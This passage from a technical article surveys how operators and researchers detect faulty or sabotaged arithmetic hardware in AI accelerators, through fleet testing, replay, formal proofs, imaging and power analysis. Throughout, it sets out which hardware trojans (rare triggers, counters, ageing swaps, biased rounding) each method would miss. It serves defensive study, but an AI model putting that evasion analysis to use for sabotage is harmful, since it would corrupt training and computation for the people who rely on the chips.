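### How operators find faulty chips

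Memory chips protect data with error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored bit has flipped. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that these codes cannot detect errors that occur during computation. If a multiplier computes 6 × 7 = 43, the memory stores 43 with a valid code. To find such an error, an operator has to know the right answer or repeat the computation.

Before deploying each machine, the cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues runs stress tests on it, then trains a small language model on it and compares the results with precomputed values. The provider repeats these tests whenever a customer returns a machine. At Alibaba, tests before service found 90% of the faulty processors that the company identified. The real share must be lower, because the company also encountered faults that none of its tests could detect.

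**During use**, testing takes time away from paying customers. Alibaba takes about two weeks to test one group of machines and months to test the whole fleet. In one environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault, so Wang and colleagues suggest spending more time on the other 73. In a later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, two of the researchers write that strategies against these errors remain inefficient, partly because they rest on unrealistic assumptions.

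*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares the two methods Meta uses to find these corruptions. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of production, and Ripple tests machines doing live work. A Meta engineer told Data Center Knowledge that the live tests find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, but only the out-of-production tests can find the rest. Each machine goes through out-of-production testing about once every six months. If a fault that only this testing can detect starts at a random time, it therefore lasts about three months on average before the next test, and longer if that test misses it.

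Researchers are also trying to write better tests. *SiliFuzz* (2021) generates test programs automatically, using software simulators of processors to find programs likely to exercise many parts of a real processor. It runs them on many machines and compares the results. *ITHICA* (2026), by Vavelidou, Banerjee and colleagues, turns ordinary programs into tests that can also identify the faulty instruction. On more than 3,000 servers, it found 39% more defective machines than the programs' built-in checks did, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting defect induced silent data corruptions in CPUs* (2026).

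The two ByteDance papers give different figures for how well standard tests find faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues write that diagnostic suites such as Nvidia's find about 70% of them, and that finding a single one takes more than eight hours. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60%. The two papers probably mean different tests, since those of Zheng and colleagues include simple loops of matrix multiplications. By either estimate, a GPU that passes may still be faulty. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong.

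Replaying the computation that went wrong works better than running a general test. SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, starts when engineers notice something suspicious, such as a jump in the loss. It divides the cluster into two copies that process the same batch of data, with all calculations done in a fixed order so that healthy chips produce identical bits. By comparing the results passed between groups of layers, it can find the faulty group within hours. It then replays the step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing each layer's output until it finds the first wrong number and the GPU that computed it. Engineers used it to resolve 40 incidents.

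Someone has to suspect the hardware before a faulty chip can be found, and engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug first. In one case, the loss jumped during training, and it jumped again when engineers restarted from the same saved copy. The third and fourth runs were normal, which made them suspect a faulty chip, since a software bug would usually fail at the same point each time. Six of the ten runs had jumps, at different steps.

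Replaying can be impractical when errors are very rare. Some of the defective GPUs failed on every replay, while the least error-prone failed about once in 100 million replays. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for a GPU that fails once in 10,000 replays, an older replay method would take as much computation as training about three complete models.

**Checking during training** can find errors without anyone first noticing a problem. Aegis computes checksums for matrix multiplications and later repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares some results that training already computes twice to save memory. Aegis slowed training by 0.86%. After its deployment, other methods found one further incident, although they could also have missed some.

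### A flaw that every chip shares

*SiliFuzz* distinguishes two kinds of fault. An electrical defect affects one or a few chips, such as the one with the faulty core at Facebook. A logic bug, such as the Pentium's division error, is part of the design, so every chip of that design has it. A trojan that a designer or supplier inserts is also in every chip, as is one that a foundry adds to the photomasks, the templates used to print the chips.

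Records from data-center fleets show that factory tests, and many rounds of later tests, miss errors that depend on particular data or conditions. A saboteur can make a trojan depend on a condition rarer than any of these, so it should be at least as likely to pass the tests.

Operators usually find a defective chip because its results differ from those of other chips. If a trojan reacts only to the data, every chip of the design gives the same wrong answer for the same input, so replaying a training step on a second machine reproduces the error without revealing it. Tests against precomputed values also miss the error if the operator computed those values on chips with the trojan. A faulty core at Google had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It encrypted data incorrectly but could decrypt everything it had encrypted, so a test run only on that core would not have revealed the fault.

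Repeating a calculation on the same chip would not help either, because a trojan triggered by the data would produce the same error again. A second attempt usually gave the right answer for Lei and colleagues because all the faults they observed were intermittent.

Other triggers are less consistent. If two chips contain the counter trojan of Ahmed and colleagues, which acts on every fifth inference, and their counters hold different values, the chips disagree on two of every five inferences. If the limit were a billion instead of five, they would disagree very rarely. The operator would see an error that nobody could reproduce and would probably conclude that one chip was defective.

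An ageing trojan would also look like a defect. If a supplier had swapped the adder inputs in every multiplier, as Heidary and Joardar propose, differences in temperature and workload would make some chips fail months or years before others. The operator might replace each chip as it failed, as ByteDance does with GPUs that wear out.

The best clue to such a trojan would be many chips failing in the same way, for example always in the same operation and the same bit. This would not be proof, because processors from one batch may share a weakness, as Wang and colleagues note. They also found some processors in which the same part of every core was faulty, and they suspect design or manufacturing flaws. To investigate, an operator would have to keep detailed records of failures and examine the chips independently. Alibaba used test programs from the chips' manufacturer, relied on that company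 to confirm faults, and returned most of the faulty processors to it. This makes sense for defects, but a manufacturer investigating a trojan might be the one that inserted it.

### Comparing with another design

To find an error that all chips of one design share, an operator has to compare them with something that does not contain the trojan, such as another company's chip or a software model. This is easy with integer arithmetic, because the sum of products of 8-bit integers is the same on any correct chip, whatever the order of addition, as long as it fits in the accumulator. A single wrong bit in that sum would be evidence of a fault. The comparison becomes less strict once the chips convert the sum back to 8 bits, because even correct chips may round differently.

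Correct chips can differ in their floating-point results. Ma and colleagues got exact agreement between healthy machines only because the machines ran the same calculations in the same order. Another company's chip may add the products in a different order or keep a different number of bits. DeepSeek measured errors of nearly 2% on Nvidia's H800 because the chip keeps few bits in its running sums, so an operator who compared it with Intel's Gaudi, which adds in FP32, would have to accept differences of that size. Even when two chips keep more bits in their sums, they can round to neighbouring BF16 numbers, which are 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

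Comparing the text that a language model generates on two chips is even less useful. A difference in the last bit of a number can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. The operator has to give each layer the same input on both chips and compare the layer's outputs.

During inference, these allowances give an attacker limited help, because an error of 1% in one activation rarely changes a network's answer and a flipped top exponent bit would stand out in any comparison. To go undetected, a harmful trojan would therefore mostly have to rely on its trigger staying inactive during the test.

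Small errors matter more in training, where a constant bias can add up. An operator could look for such a bias by averaging many comparisons between two chips. Suppose the chips differ by about 0.4% in random directions, and a trojan adds a constant bias of 0.01%. Over 40,000 independent comparisons, the random differences average out to about 0.002%, so the bias would be visible. The operator could not tell from the average whether a trojan caused it. The H800's short sums and the correct rounding that ruined GPT-2 runs were both biased, so chips from two honest manufacturers could easily differ by such a bias.

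If a software model reproduced all of a chip's rounding, any deviation from the model would be an error. Researchers have begun to build such models for Nvidia's tensor cores from measurements of the chips. If those chips contained a trojan that was always active, though, the researchers might mistake its effect for normal rounding and include it in the model.

Such a model would run far more slowly than the chip, so an operator could check only a sample of the training steps. If the operator checks one step in 1,000, chosen at random, a trojan that corrupts a single step has a 99.9% chance of escaping detection. A trojan that visibly corrupts 1,000 steps has a 37% chance, and one that visibly corrupts 10,000 has almost no chance.

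## What tests and formal proofs can show about a multiplier array

An operator who checks one training step in 1,000 can't be certain about the other 999. A stronger guarantee would require showing that every multiplier in the chip gives the right result for every possible input. A single MAC is the smallest circuit for which someone could try to show this.

### Trying every input

At 700 MHz, a tester can try all 65,536 input pairs of an 8-bit multiplier in 94 microseconds. Adding a 32-bit running sum as a third input raises the count to 2⁴⁸ cases, which take about 4.7 days. With 16-bit operands and the same running sum, there are 2⁶⁴ cases, which take about 835 years.

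In an array like that of the first TPU, most of the 2⁴⁸ cases never occur. The partial sum comes from at most 255 elements above, each of which adds a product between −16,256 and 16,384. The sum can therefore take at most 8.3 million values instead of 4.3 billion, so testing one element takes no more than 13 minutes. Testing a column one element at a time would take about 28 hours, and all 256 columns can run at once. Exhaustive tests of 8-bit arrays are therefore slow but feasible, although the accumulators below the grid need their own tests.

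Random tests are much weaker. An hour of random inputs at 700 MHz covers only 0.9% of the 2⁴⁸ cases, so a trojan that acts in just one of them has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

All these counts assume that the result depends only on the current inputs. If it also depends on the previous inputs, 2⁴⁸ cases become 2⁹⁶, which would take more than three trillion years to test. A hidden counter is even worse, because the tester doesn't know it exists and can't set it to a chosen value, so no number of tested inputs can prove that the result is always correct.

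Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on wires that rarely change, where attackers like to connect their triggers. Islam, Sah and Katkoori (2020), in *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs*, estimate where these wires are in adders and multipliers without simulating the circuit. If a signal follows a bell curve around zero and its successive values have a correlation of ρ, the sign bit changes in a share of cycles equal to

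arccos(ρ) / π

For zero-mean Gaussian data, the sign bit changes in half of all cycles if consecutive values are unrelated, but in only 4.5% if their correlation is ρ = 0.99. The high-order bits of smoothly varying data therefore change much less often than those of random test data. A trigger that is rare in normal use may be common in a random test, so a careful attacker has to make it rare in both.

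### Proving that two circuits are the same

Equivalence checking covers all inputs without trying them one by one. The software connects two circuits to the same inputs and looks for an input on which any output bit differs. If it proves that none exists, the circuits compute the same function.

This comparison also works for circuits that store data. The software matches each register in one circuit with a register in the other and treats the stored values as extra inputs. A hidden counter has no match in the clean circuit, so the software can find it without waiting for the counter to reach its limit.

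Two techniques are standard for these proofs. A SAT solver turns the question into a logical formula and searches for values that make it true, ruling out many combinations at a time. A binary decision diagram represents the circuit's function as a graph that branches on the input bits in a fixed order. Two circuits with the same function produce the same graph, so they are easy to compare.

Decision diagrams work well for adders because a diagram that processes two numbers from the lowest bit upwards only has to store the carry. A bit in the middle of a product depends on many pairs of input bits, so the diagram has to store most of the input so far. Li, Li and Xu (2026) report in *Arisca* that the memory this requires often explodes for integer multipliers, and that SAT solvers often need exponentially more time for heavily optimized ones. SAT solvers do better when the two multipliers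 being compared have nearly the same structure, because the solver can then match internal signals and prove equivalence in small steps.

### A proof for a two-bit multiplier

An algebraic method works better for multipliers. It treats bits as the numbers 0 and 1 and turns each gate into an equation. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "exactly one of x and y" (exclusive or, XOR) becomes x + y − 2xy. Since every bit is 0 or 1, the method can replace x² with x.

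Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026), in *Avoiding Big Integers*, write the specification of a multiplier as a polynomial that must equal zero. For inputs a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ and output s₃s₂s₁s₀, it is

8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)

A simple two-bit multiplier computes s₀ = a₀b₀ and three more partial products, p = a₁b₀, q = a₀b₁ and r = a₁b₁. A half adder, which adds two bits, combines p and q into

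s₁ = p + q − 2pq, with the carry c = pq

and a second one combines r and c into

s₂ = r + c − 2rc, with the carry s₃ = rc.

The proof starts from the specification and replaces each output with the formula of the gate that produces it, working back towards the inputs. The second half adder gives

8s₃ + 4s₂ = 8rc + 4r + 4c − 8rc = 4r + 4c

and the first one gives

4c + 2s₁ = 4pq + 2p + 2q − 4pq = 2p + 2q.

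The output terms reduce to 4r + 2p + 2q + s₀, or 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀. This equals (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀), so the whole polynomial is zero and the multiplier is correct for all 16 input pairs.

Suppose instead that an ordinary OR gate, whose formula is r + c − rc, produces s₂. The calculation then leaves a remainder of 4rc = 4a₀a₁b₀b₁. This is zero unless all four input bits are 1, so the multiplier is wrong only for 3 × 3, where it returns 13 instead of 9. The remainder gives both the failing input pair and the size of the error, without any search. The same calculation on a wider multiplier would expose the kind of flaw that Biham and colleagues used to break RSA.

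### Optimized circuits

In the example, the terms containing rc disappeared because the two outputs of the second half adder were replaced together. In a large circuit, one output may be replaced long before the other, and the number of extra terms grows in the meantime. According to Hofstadler and colleagues, the intermediate polynomials often reach millions of terms.

Proof software limits this growth by finding the adders in the circuit first. A half adder never outputs 1 for both its sum and its carry, so any term that contains both is zero. But chip-design software merges and rearranges gates to save area or time, which makes the adders hard to recognize.

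Li and colleagues compared four programs on 310 multipliers for 64-bit numbers, with a limit of 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per circuit. They also ran the programs on the same multipliers after each of two standard optimizations, resyn3 and dc2. The table shows how many multipliers each program proved correct.

| Program | As generated | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
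| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

Arisca runs several strategies in parallel and stops when one succeeds, because no single strategy suits every design. It also accepts specifications other than plain multiplication. It verified a MAC that multiplies a 63-bit number by a 65-bit one and adds a 128-bit number in 2.44 seconds. It verified a dot product of two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers in 0.31 seconds, whereas exhaustive testing would require 2²⁵⁶ cases.

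Hofstadler and colleagues' program, TalisMan2.0, verified each of the 207 multipliers in its test set within 300 seconds. The set consisted of 192 unoptimized 64-bit designs and 15 optimized ones with 32 to 128 bits. The specification of a 64-bit multiplier contains coefficients as large as 2¹²⁷, so the program avoids long numbers by calculating with remainders after division by eight different primes of about 16 bits. If the result is zero for all eight, it is also zero for ordinary integers, because no nonzero value in the possible range is divisible by all of them.

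TalisMan2.0 also uses sample inputs to guess simple relations between signals, then tries to prove them with a SAT solver. With purely random samples, a signal that is 1 only when 20 others are all 1 looks like a constant 0. Random tests miss triggers for the same reason. The solver rejects such a wrong guess, but repairing it takes time. When the researchers switched back to random samples, the program failed on 24 multipliers.

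*BoolE* (2025) describes a program that recovers the hidden adders before the proof begins. On one family of optimized multipliers, RevSCA-2.0 alone could not verify designs larger than 24 bits within 72 hours, but proofs succeeded for up to 128 bits when the program was used first.

The multipliers in neural accelerators are usually much narrower, so their width is rarely the obstacle to a proof about an accelerator. A BF16 multiplier multiplies 8-bit significands, an FP16 multiplier 11-bit ones and an FP32 multiplier 24-bit ones, counting the leading 1 that the format does not store.

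These results leave some doubt about how well the programs would handle sabotage. Hofstadler and colleagues tested only correct multipliers. In a faulty one, terms that should cancel remain, which may slow the proof. The programs also contain errors. Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0 rejected some correct multipliers and that AMulet sometimes replaced part of a circuit with the wrong adder. Hofstadler and colleagues plan to have their program record its proofs so that a separate program can check each step.

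### Truncated and floating-point arithmetic

An exact multiplier has only one correct output for each pair of inputs, but designers often give up exactness to save area. A truncated multiplier does this by leaving out some of the circuitry for the lowest bits. *On the Systematic Creation of Faithfully Rounded Commutative Truncated Booth Multipliers* (2024) is about faithfully rounded designs of this kind, which return one of the two representable numbers on either side of the exact product.

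Suppose a multiplier can return only multiples of 256, and its specification allows either multiple next to the exact product. If the exact product is 1,000, both 768 and 1,024 are acceptable. A trojan that always chose the lower multiple would meet the specification but make results too low by 128 on average, if the remainders are evenly spread. This bias could add up during training. To rule it out, the specification has to fix every output bit instead of only limiting the error.

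Floating-point addition is harder to describe with a polynomial. The circuit compares two exponents, shifts one fraction to line it up with the other, adds them, shifts the result and rounds it. The size of each shift depends on the data, so a proof has to cover many cases. Arisca accepts only additions and multiplications of integers. It could verify the part of a floating-point multiplier that multiplies the fractions, but the exponents and rounding would need another method. Engineers published a proof for the Pentium 4's floating-point multiplier in 2002.

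A formal proof is unnecessary for a 16-bit floating-point multiplier on its own, because a tester can try all 2³² input pairs in about six seconds. If the multiplier's product is then added to an FP32 sum, there are 2⁶⁴ cases, and testing them all at the same rate would take 835 years.

### A proof needs something to compare with

An integer MAC can be specified in one line of arithmetic, but the correct output of a tensor core is much less clear. The IEEE 754 standard defines how to round a single addition or multiplication, but a tensor core adds several products at once, and vendors don't publish exactly how. Researchers have to infer the method from the chip's outputs for carefully chosen inputs.

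*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) formally models three generations of Nvidia's tensor cores. Its tests use inputs whose results depend on the rounding rule, and the chips followed none of the rules in IEEE 754. An earlier study had concluded that the chips round toward zero, but on the two older generations, 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ gave exactly 2. Rounding toward zero would have given the next FP32 number below 2.

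This can happen because tensor cores cut off low-order bits before adding, as DeepSeek found. In one test in *Hawkeye* (2026), a product of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ came out as 2⁻²⁴, while rounding to the nearest even value would have given 2⁻²³. Each number is therefore cut toward zero before the addition, which is different from rounding the finished sum toward zero. In the earlier example, 2⁻⁴⁰ is cut to zero, so nothing is subtracted from 2.

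The order of additions also affects the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) infers this order from the hardware's external behavior. Each matrix instruction combines a fixed number of products in a single rounding step and then passes the sum to the next instruction. A sum of 4,096 products takes 256 rounding steps if that number is 16, and 512 if it is 8. Programs that multiply a matrix by a single vector often divide each sum among many threads and combine the partial sums in pairs, which gives another order.

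*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* covers eleven GPUs. It reports that an earlier model of the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, gave different results from the real chip for some inputs, and it changes the model to match the chip. If a trojan had caused the difference, the new model would reproduce the trojan's effect.

The vendor is better placed to prove the design correct because its engineers know what they meant to build. A buyer who wants an independent proof would need the vendor's specification and the circuit design. Without these, comparing a chip with a reconstructed model can still reveal that the chip differs from those the researchers measured.

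### Finding a trojan without triggering it

Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, avoided the need for a complete arithmetic specification. They designed a circuit that recognizes MNIST digits and inserted trojans that redirect its data. A particular sequence of inputs triggers the trojans, which act after a set number of clock cycles. The researchers simulated the circuit with randomly chosen images for seven days without triggering them.

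They then activated the trojans deliberately and measured the accuracy on 5,000 images.

| Altered data path | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| One of the nine pixels that enter the calculation together | 96.96% |
| About half of them | 45.42% |
| All of them | 11.40% |
| Weights | 6.32% |
| Weights copied to the output | 99.64% |

The last trojan leaks the weights to an outsider without changing the answers, so no accuracy test could find it. On average, the trojans added 0.4% to the circuit's area and 0.33% to its power.

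A commercial tool for model checking, which examines all possible behaviors of a circuit, found every trojan in an average of 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues used it to check whether any data could reach the calculation without coming from the memory, and whether weights could reach the chip's output without passing through the calculation. The tool only had to find a forbidden path, which it could do without the trigger occurring and without verifying that any product was correct.

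That makes the method fast but also limits it. A trojan that changes a product inside a MAC uses no forbidden path, since the wrong number leaves by the same wires as the right one. Detecting it requires a proof about the arithmetic. Both kinds of proof would cover the case where a counter like FINN-Tro's triggers, which never happens in FINN's own single-input check, but only the arithmetic proof would be certain to detect the trojan's effect.

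Someone also has to work out what to test or prove, and language models may help with this. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, survey programs that use these models to identify what needs protection, describe possible attacks, and write tests and formal properties. They warn that such output is useful only if simulation or proof confirms it.

Hasan and colleagues used an automated workflow to test a part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, that receives commands for configuring the rest of the chip. This part accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission. The test software recorded 30 of them reaching other units, and the last went to an unused address that nobody monitored. The researchers do not claim that a complete system would be vulnerable, since another circuit may check permissions first.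 They found a missing access check in an untampered design and did not test the multiplier array, so the case study gives no evidence that the workflow could find a trojan in the arithmetic.

Accelerators in general have received little scrutiny of this kind. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 overview by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, notes that most research covers GPUs and that no standard platform exists for checking the security of accelerators. Methods that check a design before manufacture scale poorly to large circuits, while tests on finished chips run at full speed but reveal few internal signals.

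### From the design to the chip

A proof about a design does not cover later changes, such as those a foundry can make to the layout or photomasks. Most proofs also ignore timing, so they do not detect the gates that Ghandali and colleagues slowed or the swapped adder inputs that wear out a multiplier.

Researchers can check the manufactured chip by removing its layers and comparing electron-microscope images with the design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) summarizes the best-known trial, by Puschner and colleagues. They used four real chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. They could not insert trojans into finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and looked for mismatches between the files and the chips.

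Their software found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometer chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, or about one per 3,000. An array of 65,536 MACs with 500 cells each would have 33 million cells, so the same rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms for people to check.

Dorschel and colleagues later analyzed the same images with a method that compares the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The method detected all the changes in the original trial. But that result depends on which cells an attacker swaps, so they also measured how often the method would miss swaps within the ten most similar pairs of cells from each process.

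| Process | Swaps that the via method missed |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | nearly all in the most similar pair, almost none in the others |
| 65 nm | about 20% or fewer in eight pairs, about half in two |
| 40 nm | all in the most similar pair, varying rates in the others |
| 28 nm | most in five pairs, far fewer in the others |

The indistinguishable pair at 90 nanometers is an XOR gate and its inverse. Dorschel and colleagues' processor backdoor needed only three swaps between such gates in a 65-nanometer design, and two swaps between other look-alike cells at 28 nanometers.

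Ordinary tests work best on the changes that this kind of imaging is most likely to miss, such as swaps between look-alike cells. If someone replaced the XOR gate behind s₂ in the two-bit multiplier with its inverse, all 16 products would be wrong by 4, and the first test would reveal the swap. The swap would need a trigger to stay hidden, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that adding one would require many more replacements. They also suggest leaving look-alike cells out of sensitive designs as a precaution.

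These images show the cells at the bottom of the chip, not the wiring above them. A foundry could swap two input wires of an adder without changing any cell, so the inspector would also have to image the metal layers.

Imaging also destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a second set of masks to put a trojan into only part of a batch. If 1% of the chips contain it, an inspector who takes five chips apart has a 4.9% chance of picking at least one altered chip. A 95% chance requires taking apart about 300. Fleet screening could help, since the altered chips would behave differently from the rest if the trojan ever acted.

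### Measuring power

A tester can look for trojans without damaging the chip by comparing its power consumption with that of a "golden" chip, which *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines as one known to be free of malicious changes. Warnecke and colleagues pointed out that no such chip exists if the trojan is in the design. The same paper warns that a foundry can also disable detection circuits that a designer adds to the chip.

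Trojan-free chips also differ from each other because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. Suppose their power varies by 5%, while a trojan adds 0.33%, the average for Chen and colleagues' trojans. A reading from one chip would not show whether it contained a trojan. The tester would need more than 1,800 chips with the trojan and as many without it before the difference was twice the expected random error. Measuring a small part of the chip at a time makes the trojan's share of the measured power larger. In a multiplier array, the tester could also compare identical elements with each other, but this fails if the supplier put the trojan into all of them.

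The published power figures for trojans in neural accelerators are mostly estimates of how much power the trojan adds. They do not show how often a tester would find the trojan or raise a false alarm, so there is no error rate to compare with the 37 of 40 from imaging.

### Which method would find which trojan

The table assumes that the buyer has the circuit design and an independent specification for the proof, and that the images show only the cells. Using checksums and repeating calculations while the chip is in use can complement all three methods.

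| Trojan | Tests on the chip | Proof about the design | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product for one pair of 8-bit numbers, in the supplier's design | yes, by trying all pairs | yes | no, because the chip matches the design |
| The same error, added by a foundry | yes, by trying all pairs on every element | no | probably |
| Counter or long trigger in the supplier's design | only if it fires during the test | yes | no |
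| Counter or long trigger added by a foundry | only if it fires during the test | no | probably, because it needs many cells |
| Gate swapped for a look-alike by a foundry, without a trigger | yes | no | often not |
| Swapped adder inputs | not while the chip is new | no | no |
| Gates slowed by a foundry | rarely | no | uncertain |
| Biased rounding within the permitted error, in the supplier's design | only with an exact reference | only if the specification fixes every bit | no |
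| Wrong key in a locked chip | yes, if the tests reach the affected inputs | no | no |
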